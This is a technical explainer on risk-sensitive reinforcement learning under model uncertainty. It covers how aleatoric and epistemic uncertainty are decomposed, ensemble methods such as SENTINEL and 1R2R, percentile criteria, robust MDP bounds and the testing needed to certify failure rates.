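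Training gives every weight its own normal distribution, and one draw of all the weights is one candidate model. Varying $z_t$ while the weights stay fixed shows the effect of chance, and varying the weights shows the effect of model uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues first measure both with entropy, which expresses how hard an outcome $y$ is to predict:

$$\underbrace{H(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[H(y\mid W)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(y)-\mathbb{E}_W\big[H(y\mid W)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

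Options A, B and C from earlier sections all fail with an overall probability of 0.1, so each has a total entropy of 0.469 bits. This entropy is entirely aleatoric for A and entirely epistemic for B. For C, the average entropy within the two models is 0.357 bits, which leaves 0.112 bits of epistemic uncertainty. These figures would be the same if a failure returned −1000 instead of 0. For rewards, Depeweg and colleagues therefore use variance instead of entropy and decompose it with the law of total variance.

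They checked the entropy split on two artificial data sets of 750 points each. In the first, the noise level varied and most of the data lay in three clusters. The epistemic part was high in the gaps between the clusters. In the second, each outcome followed one of two curves with equal probability. As expected, the aleatoric part was lowest near the point where the curves cross.

Their criterion for choosing a policy penalises model uncertainty and ignores chance. In terms of rewards, it is

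$$J=\sum_{t}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\kappa\,\text{sd}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid W]\big)\Big),$$

where $\text{sd}_W$ is the standard deviation across draws of the weights and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. The penalty limits the gap between the reward the model predicts and the one the policy really earns. If the true model is a draw from the posterior, the expected size of this gap can't exceed the standard deviation. For option C the expected gap is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The "if" is important, because the posterior in question is the approximate one.

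To estimate the penalty, the algorithm draws 50 sets of weights, simulates 25 episodes with each, averages the rewards for each set and takes the standard deviation of the 50 averages. Each set of weights stays fixed for a whole episode, so this is a static model. Averaging over 25 episodes doesn't remove all the variation due to chance, so Option A, which has no model uncertainty but a within-model standard deviation of 3, would still receive a penalty of about 3/√25 = 0.6.

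Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with random dynamics. They collected about 30,000 transitions with a policy designed to keep two of the three controls between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the data leave large regions unexplored. They then trained policies with different values of $\kappa$ and compared them with policies that penalise the total standard deviation. In the true simulator, the new criterion gave a better trade-off between average cost and the gap between predicted and actual cost. A larger $\kappa$ reduced the gap but raised the average cost. The comparison is biased towards the new criterion, which is designed to reduce this gap. The experiment also doesn't show whether the policies had fewer bad episodes.

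*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), a longer version of the work, adds aversion to chance so that an expert on the plant can trade off the two kinds of risk. Other researchers later combined the entropy split with many methods, according to *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025).

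The split between chance and model uncertainty can be wrong even when the network predicts well. Because the latent values are unobserved, different combinations of weights and latent values can fit the same data equally well. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compares a common training method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method used as the gold standard for the posterior. The common training method reproduced the training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately. Depeweg and colleagues had chosen their own training method partly because it seemed to give a better split, and they wrote that this needed further study.

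Another assumption is that $z_t$ is drawn independently at each step. Heavy traffic that lasts all day doesn't fit $W$, which represents fixed properties of the environment, or $z_t$, which represents new events at each junction.

### Ensembles that predict the return

An agent can also learn about its returns without a model of the environment. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network predicts a distribution of the return for each state and action, for example as a list of quantiles. With enough data, the variance of this distribution approaches the aleatoric variance. A single network doesn't show how much its prediction might still change, so *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements et al., 2019) compares several networks.

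Let $\theta_\tau$ be the quantile that a network predicts at level $\tau$. As Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, write the estimator, the two parts are

$$\text{aleatoric}=\operatorname{Var}_\tau\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{networks}}[\theta_\tau]\big),\qquad\text{epistemic}=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{networks}}(\theta_\tau)\big].$$

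The measure of chance is the variance of the quantiles after averaging them across the networks. The measure of model uncertainty is how much the networks' estimates differ at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles.

These parts add up to the total variance, but they differ from the two parts defined earlier. For option C, the favourable model predicts 10 at every level above 0.05, and the unfavourable model predicts 10 only above 0.55. They disagree on half of the levels, where the variance between them is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. The epistemic part is half of 9, so it rises from 2.25 to 4.5, and the aleatoric part falls from 6.75 to 4.5.

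The quantile estimator gives a higher epistemic figure because it also counts disagreement about the spread of the returns. Suppose that one model returns 5 for certain, another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, and both models are equally likely. Both have a mean of 5, so the average over many episodes is not in doubt and the earlier definition gives an epistemic variance of 0. The quantile estimator gives 6.25, half of the total variance. That may suit an agent that will run only one episode, since it doesn't know how risky the episode is. It would mislead a company that wants to know how far its long-run average could differ from the forecast.

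Clements and colleagues report that two networks are enough to give a useful approximation. With two draws, the usual variance estimate is half the squared difference. For option B, this estimate is 0 when both draws come from the same model, which happens 82% of the time, and 50 otherwise. The average is the correct value of 9, but no single estimate is close to it. Larger ensembles can also miss rare models. If four networks were perfect draws from B's posterior, there would be a 66% chance that none represented the model in which B always fails.

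The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, so zero disagreement doesn't rule out error. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the distance between the prediction and the learning target to the disagreement. They use the result to choose which stored experiences an agent learns from again, preferring those with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. Agents trained this way scored significantly higher than comparable agents on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. This suggests that the estimate helps learning, but the scores don't measure whether it is too high or too low.

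SENTINEL, an algorithm by Eriksson and colleagues, uses such an ensemble to compute two-layer risk. Each of its four networks predicts a histogram of the return. Each stored transition enters a given network's training data with probability 1/3, so the networks learn from different samples. To rate an action, the agent computes the CVaR of each network's histogram and then applies a second CVaR to the four results. If the four inner values are 8, 7, 6 and 1, an outer CVaR at 0.5 gives 3.5, and one at 0.25 gives 1. With four equally weighted networks, any smaller outer level also gives 1, so a company that sets the level to 0.05 to cover the worst 5% of models gets the same result as it would for the worst 25%.

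Before the outer step, Eriksson and colleagues weight the networks to reduce the influence of those that differ most from the ensemble's average. This could partly defeat the purpose of the ensemble, because networks should differ most where data are scarce. But the published formula has a positive exponent, which would give the most distant networks the most weight, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

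The main test is a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. An episode ends after a crash or 40 steps. The table shows averages over 20 runs. UA-DQN is the algorithm of Clements and colleagues, and "added risks" means the average within-model CVaR.

| Method | Average return | CVaR of the return at 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One return-distribution network, risk-neutral | 25.96 | 19.50 | 840 |
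| UA-DQN | 24.46 | 16.90 | 1,061 |
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.56 | 20.88 | 617 |
| SENTINEL, added risks | 26.82 | 21.54 | 646 |
| SENTINEL, two-layer CVaR | 27.43 | 24.16 | 341 |

Adding the inner CVaR alone did not reduce crashes, while the two-layer version nearly halved them. This fits the earlier analysis, in which averaging over models ignores their disagreement. The comparison with UA-DQN is less informative because UA-DQN differs in its networks as well as its risk criterion. Eriksson and colleagues treat the number of crashes as a proxy for epistemic risk, although bad luck can also cause crashes. The reward function also penalises unsafe driving, so caution raised the average return, which it often doesn't do in other settings.

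### Reweighting the successors that an ensemble predicts

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed data set, without further contact with the environment. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter and colleagues use nothing but a risk measure to keep the agent from exploiting errors in its learned model, as it did in their one-step example. Their algorithm, 1R2R, starts by training seven networks and keeps the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

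1. Take a starting state from the data and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble, which counts as one mixed distribution with equal weight on each network.
3. Rate each candidate with a value network, which estimates how good it is to be in that state under the current policy.
4. Change the candidates' probabilities according to the risk measure. With CVaR at 0.5, the five candidates with the lowest values get a probability of 0.2 each and the others get none.
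5. Draw one next state from the changed probabilities, store the transition, and continue from there for a total of one or five steps.
6. Train the policy and the value network on batches that are half real and half simulated transitions.

The algorithm never calculates either kind of uncertainty. Disagreement between networks and randomness within each network's predictions both widen the range of candidate next states, and the reweighting selects from the bottom of that range. Suppose three actions each have a mean value of 10. The first leads to a familiar state worth 10. The second is unfamiliar, and the five networks predict different next states, worth 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The third is random, and every network correctly predicts those same five values with equal probability. The second and third actions have the same distribution of candidates, so CVaR at 0.4 gives both a value of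 4, and the agent prefers the first.

The protection fails where the networks agree on a wrong prediction, because the candidates then lie close together. A single Gaussian also can't represent a next state that is either red or green. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the latent input of Depeweg and colleagues avoids it.

1R2R draws from the mixed ensemble at every step, which makes it a method for resampled models with per-step risk. Over five steps with CVaR at 0.5, a path can become up to 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the ensemble predicts. Rigter and colleagues therefore used mild levels of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They argue that per-step risk suits offline learning because it discourages the policy from leaving the data at any step, but concede that it is hard to interpret and can be too cautious. 1R2R does not reweight the real transitions in each batch, so the learned values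 don't exactly match the per-step risk. Leaving out the real data made the policies much worse. In one walking task, the return's CVaR at 0.1 dropped from 46.0 to 1.8.

### Results with and without chance

The standard benchmark, D4RL, contains data from simulated robots that move without any randomness. The returns below are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On data from a half-trained policy, 1R2R with CVaR had average returns of 74.5, 80.2 and 63.9 for the three robots. MOPO, which lowers the reward wherever the learned model is uncertain, had 42.3, 28.0 and 17.8. RAMBO, an earlier method by the researchers behind 1R2R, trains the model to make pessimistic predictions for actions outside the data. It did better than both, with 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9. Rigter's thesis classes RAMBO as a robust method, meaning that it guards against model error but is neutral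 towards chance.

Training failed to converge on several of the data sets without the risk measure, and on some without the ensemble. This supports the claim that risk aversion keeps the policy near the data, but a deterministic benchmark can't show whether guarding against both chance and model uncertainty is useful.

Two of the tests with randomness address that. In the first, an agent has to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. Waiting may bring a better rate or a much worse one. In the second, the HIV problem, the agent chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. The table shows the CVaR at 0.1 of the total return, with the average return in brackets.

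| Method | Guards against | Currency | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | both | 64.0 (78.8) | 53.9 (73.5) |
| 1R2R with a single network | chance | 61.3 (80.1) | 47.3 (64.3) |
| RAMBO | model error | 28.7 (99.6) | 52.5 (73.3) |
| MOPO | model error | 55.0 (64.7) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| CODAC | both, by separate techniques | 67.6 (74.0) | 26.7 (59.9) |
| 1R2R without a risk measure | neither | 31.4 (99.7) | 41.2 (56.7) |

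Each problem seems to test mainly one kind of caution. In the currency problem, nearly all of the improvement comes from aversion to chance, since a single network does almost as well as the ensemble. RAMBO has a high average on this problem but poor results in the worst tenth. In the HIV problem, RAMBO's results are within two points of 1R2R's, so also guarding against chance added little. 1R2R is the only method in the table that did well on both problems, which is a fair argument for using it when one doesn't know which source of risk will matter.

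Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes, like gusts of wind, to two of the walking robots. The next table shows their published CVaR scores, averaged over both robots and two wind strengths. CQL and TD3+BC are risk-neutral methods that learn without a model and keep the policy close to the data.

| Data | 1R2R with CVaR | RAMBO | CODAC | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a half-trained policy | 31.2 | 25.5 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
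| From the whole training of that policy | 42.9 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Half-trained and expert policies mixed | 36.6 | 25.6 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

1R2R beats RAMBO in all three rows, so protection against chance did help these robots. But on the mixed data, it is far behind two methods that have no risk measure. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods cope badly with data from two different policies. They describe 1R2R as the best method on the first two kinds of data, but it has the best average only on the second. One data set with strong wind accounts for its deficit on the first.

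None of these experiments includes a version of 1R2R that is averse to disagreement between the networks but indifferent to chance within them. RAMBO and MOPO are only rough substitutes because they differ from 1R2R in other ways.

For each data set, Rigter and colleagues chose the risk level and the number of simulated steps that gave the best result in the true environment, so the risk levels in these tests don't describe anyone's preferences. They tuned the competing methods by online performance too, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but a hospital that has only its records couldn't choose a level this way. The chosen levels were 0.5 for currency and 0.7 for HIV, although the goal in both was the CVaR of the total return at 0.1.

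A better approximation of the posterior didn't clearly help either. On six data sets from one walking robot, Rigter and colleagues tried keeping 15 networks instead of 5, or drawing 50 candidates instead of 10. The results were mostly similar or slightly worse.

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues that agents may not need an ensemble to avoid overestimating values. The algorithm trains one value network to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each one-step learning target, and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Özalp calls this spread aleatoric, but some of it comes from the policy changing during training, so the spread can be large even in a deterministic environment. Özalp also objects to penalising epistemic uncertainty, arguing that an agent should visit unfamiliar states to learn about them. An offline agent can't do that, so this objection has little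 force against 1R2R.

### Do the estimates measure what their names suggest?

Most direct tests of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty come from supervised learning, where a network predicts labels or numbers instead of choosing actions. *Position*, the 2025 critique aimed at language-model agents, discusses experiments in which researchers tested each kind of estimate on the task meant for the other. Aleatoric estimates detected inputs unlike the training data about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. *Position* concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be separated exactly.

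An ensemble could confuse aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If every network assigns 50% each to "cat" and "dog" for an unfamiliar photograph, the entropy split gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although the networks lack relevant data. Conversely, networks trained on a few noisy labels may disagree because each fits different noise.

Another 2025 paper whose title begins *Position* calls methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete" and identifies two systematic errors. If a model is too simple for the data, the aleatoric estimate is too high because the model's leftover errors look like noise. Many methods also underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they capture only the uncertainty due to the training procedure, such as the random starting weights, and miss the variation that would come from a different data set. The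 ensemble in *probly* (2026), a software library with a benchmark, illustrates the second problem, since its ten networks differ in their starting weights and in the random batches used for training. SENTINEL at least gives each network a different part of the data.

How much such errors matter depends on where the agent applies its risk measure. Suppose that the returns are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 from chance and 4 from model uncertainty. The total standard deviation is 5. If an estimator wrongly attributes all of it to chance, the deductions from the mean for CVaR at 0.2 change as follows:

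| Objective | Correct split | Everything labelled chance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Two-layer risk | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Risk over models | 5.6 | 0 |

Marginal risk, which 1R2R applies at each step, needs only the total spread to be right, a practical advantage when the split between chance and model uncertainty can't be trusted. If the split is wrong, an agent that guards only against model uncertainty could lose all of its protection without any sign of a problem. Rigter and colleagues instead see poor calibration as a possible reason to use two-layer risk, but the designer would first have to know which estimate is wrong and by how much.

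On real data, nobody knows the correct split between the two uncertainties. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore use 13 partly artificial data sets with known posteriors, so researchers can calculate the correct uncertainties and compare the estimates with them directly. They also examine how strongly the two estimates are entangled and how much they depend on modelling choices. Because definitions of the two uncertainties differ, they check the estimates against several of them. This is sensible, since option C's epistemic variance is 2.25 or 4.5 depending on the definition.

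Calibration must also be checked by comparing predictions with outcomes. If an agent's model gives a 10% chance that the return will fall below some level, this should happen in about one episode in ten. The gap that Depeweg and colleagues measured is a check of this kind for average costs. The main tables for SENTINEL and 1R2R report policy performance, which doesn't establish calibration, because a badly calibrated agent can still perform well if its errors happen to make it cautious in the right places.

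### The size of the systems tested

The reinforcement-learning systems in these tests are small. 1R2R uses five networks, each with four layers of 200 units, or roughly 100,000 weights. The state in its currency problem is three numbers, and one run took 16 to 24 hours on a single ordinary graphics card. SENTINEL uses four networks, and its test involves a road with ten other cars. The Atari experiments of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues have the most varied environments, but they concern learning speed rather than risk.

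Larger systems would need other kinds of networks. Rigter and colleagues say an obvious next step is to use models that can handle several distinct outcomes and high-dimensional observations, and they cite work on world models, learned simulators that predict what an agent will observe. A Gaussian for each of six concentrations is easy to sample and compare, but with camera images the agent would also need a way to judge which predicted scenes are bad.

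For language-model agents, *Position* describes some recent methods that combine several uncertainty estimates and abstain if any one is too high. This can work even if the estimates don't cleanly separate chance from model uncertainty, because the system only has to decide whether to answer. However, this approach doesn't provide a risk level, and an agent that must choose between two uncertain actions can't always abstain.

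## From posterior risk to a guarantee in the real environment

A planner computes risk levels from its beliefs about the environment, but a taxi company that reads "1% risk" in the output wants to know how often the policy will fail on real roads. How well the 1% predicts that rate depends on whether the planner's prior and model are right, and on what the 1% refers to, because people use "1% risk" for three different claims.

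### Three claims about a failure rate

Let $D$ be the data and $q$ a policy's true failure rate, the share of episodes that would fail if the policy ran forever in the real environment.

| Claim | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | $\mathbb{E}[q\mid D]\le p$ | The agent's probability that the next episode fails is at most $p$ |
| Rate guarantee | $\Pr(q\le\varepsilon\mid D)\ge1-\delta$ | The agent is at least $1-\delta$ sure that the true rate is at most $\varepsilon$ |
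| Frequentist guarantee | $\Pr_D(q\le\hat\varepsilon(D)\mid q)\ge1-\delta$ for every $q$ | Whatever the true rate is, the method states a correct limit $\hat\varepsilon$ for at least a share $1-\delta$ of the data sets it could receive |

Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that a Bayesian guarantee takes the data as given and treats the true model as random, while a frequentist guarantee does the reverse.

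Options A, B and C from earlier sections all have an average failure probability of 0.1. The agent is 90% sure that B and C have a true failure rate of at most 0.05, and it is certain that A's is higher. A guarantee on the average therefore can't replace a guarantee on the true rate, although each gives a bound on the other.

Suppose that the agent is 95% sure of a rate of at most 1%, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. In the remaining 5% of its beliefs, the policy could fail every time. The average is therefore at most

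$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid D]\le(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon+\delta\le\varepsilon+\delta,$$

which is 0.0595 here. A policy described as "at most 1% failures, with 95% confidence" may thus have a nearly 6% chance of failing in its next episode. Most of this comes from the doubt $\delta$, so lowering $\varepsilon$ further would hardly help.

In the other direction, Markov's inequality applies. If the rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability $x$, the average is at least $x\varepsilon$, so

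$$\Pr(q>\varepsilon\mid D)\le\frac{p}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the posterior average failure rate is 0.01, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 0.1 is at most 10%. To be 95% sure from the average alone that the true rate is at most 1%, the company would need an average of 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 episodes.

A frequentist guarantee does not by itself give the probability that a particular policy is good. Suppose a test passes a bad policy only 5% of the time, and a company submits 1,000 policies that are all bad. About 50 pass, and all of them are wrongly certified, even though the test has the error rate it guarantees. To estimate how many certified policies are good, we also need to know how common good policies were among those submitted, which is the information a prior supplies.

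### The percentile criterion

The best-known way to build a rate guarantee into planning is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed for environments whose parameters come from data. It looks for the policy with the highest value $y$ that the expected return reaches with posterior probability $1-\delta$:

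$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{with}\quad\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\ge y\,\big|\,D\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

This is VaR at level $\delta$ applied to the expected returns of a static model. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is the probability of success, so a value of 0.99 at $\delta=0.05$ is equivalent to the rate guarantee of at most 1% failures with 95% belief.

For other returns, the percentile criterion bounds the mean return but not how low the return can be in a single episode. Option A's value under this criterion is 9 for any $\delta$, although one episode in ten returns 0. When the return has a maximum, a bound on the mean does somewhat limit how often bad episodes occur. If no episode can return more than 10 and the mean is at least 9, at most one episode in five can return 5 or less.

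A company that needs a stronger limit can put a risk measure $\rho$ inside the criterion:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{with}\quad\Pr\big(\rho(G\mid M)\ge y\,\big|\,D\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

This is two-layer risk with VaR as the outer measure. If the inner measure $\rho$ is VaR at level $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is that, with posterior probability $1-\delta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes return less than $y$. The table uses CVaR at level 0.2 as the inner measure.

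| Value | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile criterion, δ = 0.2 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| With inner CVaR, δ = 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Percentile criterion, δ = 0.05 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| With inner CVaR, δ = 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, but Delage and Mannor found cases that can be solved efficiently. In one, the transition probabilities are known and the unknown rewards have a normal posterior. The expected return of any policy is then also normal, and its $\delta$-quantile is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For $\delta$ up to 0.5, this quantile is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so standard convex optimisation finds the maximum.

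For unknown transitions with a Dirichlet posterior, they use an approximation. Write the policy's true transition matrix as the posterior mean $\hat P$ plus an error $\tilde P$, and let $\hat X=(I-\gamma\hat P)^{-1}$ and $\hat V=\hat Xr$. Expanding the value function in powers of the error gives

$$V=\hat V+\gamma\hat X\tilde P\hat V+\gamma^2\hat X\tilde P\hat X\tilde P\hat V+\dots$$

The linear term averages zero, and the average of the quadratic term depends only on the posterior covariances, which are easy to calculate. Delage and Mannor therefore maximise $\hat V$ plus the average quadratic term, weighted by the probabilities of the starting states. In the two-state example with an unknown probability $X$ of staying in Start, the posterior-mean model gives 1.333. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 1.383, close to the correct posterior mean of 1.386.

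This objective doesn't contain $\delta$, so the method returns the same policy at every confidence level. This is justified because the mean and the $\delta$-quantile are close when there is enough data. If $N^*$ is the smallest number of observations of any state-action pair, the policy is within the order of $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$ of the best percentile value. Chebyshev's inequality gives the same rate, because the posterior standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N^*}$ and the quantile lies at most $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations below the mean. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes ten times as much data for the same bound. The bound is useless if the data hardly cover even one action, which is when a company most needs caution.

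In 2012, Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling suggested averaging over several percentiles instead of using one. Their "k-of-N" version draws $N$ models from the posterior, ranks them by the policy's expected return, and scores the policy on the $k$ worst. They treat this as a game against an opponent and solve it approximately. Their condition for solving a problem efficiently holds for CVaR and the worst case, at least for a fixed number of steps, but not for a single percentile. Since CVaR never exceeds VaR at the same level, a policy with a CVaR of $y$ over models also satisfies the percentile criterion at $y$.

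### The worst case inside credible regions

Most later work replaces the percentile criterion with a robust MDP, which dynamic programming can solve. A credible region is a set that contains the unknown quantity with a chosen posterior probability. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the method has four steps:

1. For every state and action, compute the posterior mean $\bar p$ of the transition probabilities.
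2. Find the smallest radius such that the true probability vector lies within that distance of $\bar p$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$. Petrik and Russell measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between the two vectors. They draw vectors from the posterior, sort them by distance and read off the radius.
3. Run value iteration with the worst vector in each region:
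$$\hat v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\Big].$$
4. Report the resulting policy and its value $\hat v$ in the starting state as a lower bound on the expected return.

The chance that any one region misses the truth is at most $\delta/(SA)$. There are $SA$ regions, so all of them contain the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, the true average next value is never below the one used in step 3, so applying the true Bellman equation for the chosen policy to $\hat v$ never lowers it. Repeated application converges to the policy's true value, so $\hat v$ is a lower bound on that value. By Theorem 3.3 of Petrik and Russell, the bound holds for all policies at once with posterior probability $1-\delta$.

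A frequentist version has regions based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no prior. Its radius after $n$ observations is

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With 20 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.05$, a radius of 0.1 requires more than 4,100 observations of every state-action pair, and few real data sets have close to that many.

Credible regions are usually smaller but still give loose bounds. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a single transition to one of three final states, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. At $\delta=0.2$, the worst probability vector in the credible region gives the state with reward −1 a probability of 0.18, so the lower bound on the expected reward is 0.025. The exact 0.2-quantile is 0.153,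 although the paper prints 0.17. The posterior probability that the expected reward is below 0.025 is only about 2%, a tenth of the 20% that $\delta$ allows.

The region is too large because it also covers uncertainty that doesn't affect the reward. The agent is quite unsure how the probability divides between the two good states, so the region has to be wide enough to include every likely division. But in the worst case, all of that width goes toward making the bad state more likely. Petrik and Russell give two general reasons why credible regions are larger than necessary. They protect against every possible value function, although only the computed one matters, and they protect every policy, although the company will run only one.

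Rectangularity, the assumption that each region can produce its own worst case independently, adds more slack. Suppose a policy's expected return is the sum of ten independent uncertain quantities, one per state, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The 5% quantile of the sum lies 5.2 below its mean. Adding the 0.5% quantiles of the ten quantities instead gives a value 25.8 below the mean, about five times as far. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem for models whose transition probabilities share parameters. Its uncertainty sets preserve the connections between states but are hard to optimise over, so the paper offers a series of looser sets that are easier to solve and still contain the original. In its experiments, the estimates were substantially tighter than those from a separate interval for each transition.

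### Bounds that follow the value function

If only one value function matters, the method can fit its regions to that function. But the value function depends on the regions, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess at the value function and corrects it. For each state and action, it finds the $\delta/(SA)$-quantile of the average next value under the posterior. It then builds a small region that contains at least one probability vector whose average next value is that low, and solves the robust MDP. If the regions don't cover the new value function, the algorithm adds it to the list of functions to cover and repeats.

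Theorem 4.3 guarantees that the lower bound is correct with posterior probability $1-\delta$ when RSVF stops. If RSVF doesn't stop, one can use ordinary credible regions for the states and actions that keep it from stopping.

Lobo and colleagues remove the regions entirely. They solve a Bayesian-risk MDP with a fixed posterior and VaR at level $\delta/S$ as the risk measure, dividing $\delta$ by $S$ because a deterministic policy uses only one action in each state. With $S=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, the agent draws models from the posterior and takes the 0.1% quantile in every backup, so it needs several thousand draws. The solution is a lower bound on the percentile value because, as before, none of the $S$ quantiles is too high with posterior probability $1-\delta$.

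This method is equivalent to a robust MDP with regions that depend on the value function. Lobo and colleagues prove that with plentiful data and the same confidence level, any credible region extends further than these implicit regions in at least one direction. At a level of 0.05, it extends at least 1.9 times as far in that direction with 5 states and at least 5.0 times as far with 50. The gap between the computed bound and the best percentile value shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the amount of data $N$ grows.

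Their experiments compare policies at $\delta=0.05$. The table shows the 5% quantile of expected return across posterior models not used in training.

| Method | River-swim | Inventory | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR in the Bellman equation | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |
| Credible regions | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Credible regions with optimised weights | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
| Posterior mean (no guarantee) | 61.8 | 460.6 | −6,933 |
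| Hoeffding regions | 51.5 | 0.0 | −9,127 |

The VaR method is clearly better in the population problem. In river-swim, its difference from credible regions is smaller than the margin of error, and in the inventory problem the posterior-mean method does slightly better. At $\delta=0.3$, the posterior-mean method also beats the VaR method in river-swim and the population problem, which makes sense because a mild quantile is close to the mean. All these scores come from models drawn from the same posterior that the methods planned with, so they show which method optimises the percentile criterion best but don't test whether the bounds hold in a real environment.

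Petrik and Russell ran something closer to such a test. They drew true models from the prior, which made the prior correct by design, then generated data sets and counted how often the stated lower bound exceeded the policy's true value. At 95% confidence, such violations should occur about 5% of the time. For a single transition to five states with known values, RSVF's violation rate was 5%, while credible and Hoeffding regions had no violations in 200 data sets. For complete MDPs, every robust method, including RSVF, had a rate of 0%. If RSVF's true rate in river-swim had been 5%, the chance of no violations in 100 repetitions would have been 0.6%. So a confidence level that is exact for one backup becomes too cautious over a whole MDP, as the example with ten quantities suggests.

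A company that uses these policies doesn't have to report the loose bounds. Once a policy is fixed, the company can estimate the 5% quantile of the policy's expected return directly from, say, 10,000 new posterior draws, with only a small sampling error. The NP-hardness applies only to finding the best policy.

### Testing the finished policy

All these bounds depend on the posterior over models. A company can avoid most of that dependence by running the finished policy in the real environment and counting failures. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, and no trial fails.

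A Bayesian can put a prior directly on $q$. With a uniform prior, the posterior after $n$ failure-free trials is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and $n+1$. (The Beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes.) The probability that the rate exceeds 1% is then

$$\Pr(q>0.01\mid D)=0.99^{\,n+1},$$

which drops below 0.05 at $n=298$. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, the exponent is $n+99$ and 200 trials are enough.

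A frequentist asks how likely a bad policy is to pass testing. If the policy's true failure rate is above 1%, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is less than $0.99^n$, which falls below 0.05 at $n=299$.

| Basis of the claim | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 298 |
| Beta(1, 99) prior | 200 |
| Binomial bound without a prior | 299 |

The Bayesian and frequentist claims differ, although they require almost the same number of successes. After 298 successes, the Bayesian is 95% sure that this policy's failure rate is at most 1%. After 299, the frequentist knows only that a policy with a failure rate above 1% would have failed the test at least 95% of the time.

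A guarantee on the average failure rate requires much less testing. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean after $n$ failure-free trials is $1/(n+2)$, which falls to 1% at $n=98$. At that point, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds 1% is 37%.

If one trial fails, the binomial bound needs 473 trials instead of 299, and the company has to decide before it starts whether it will extend the test after a failure. If it kept testing until the results met the bound, a bad policy would have more than a 5% chance of passing. A good policy can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

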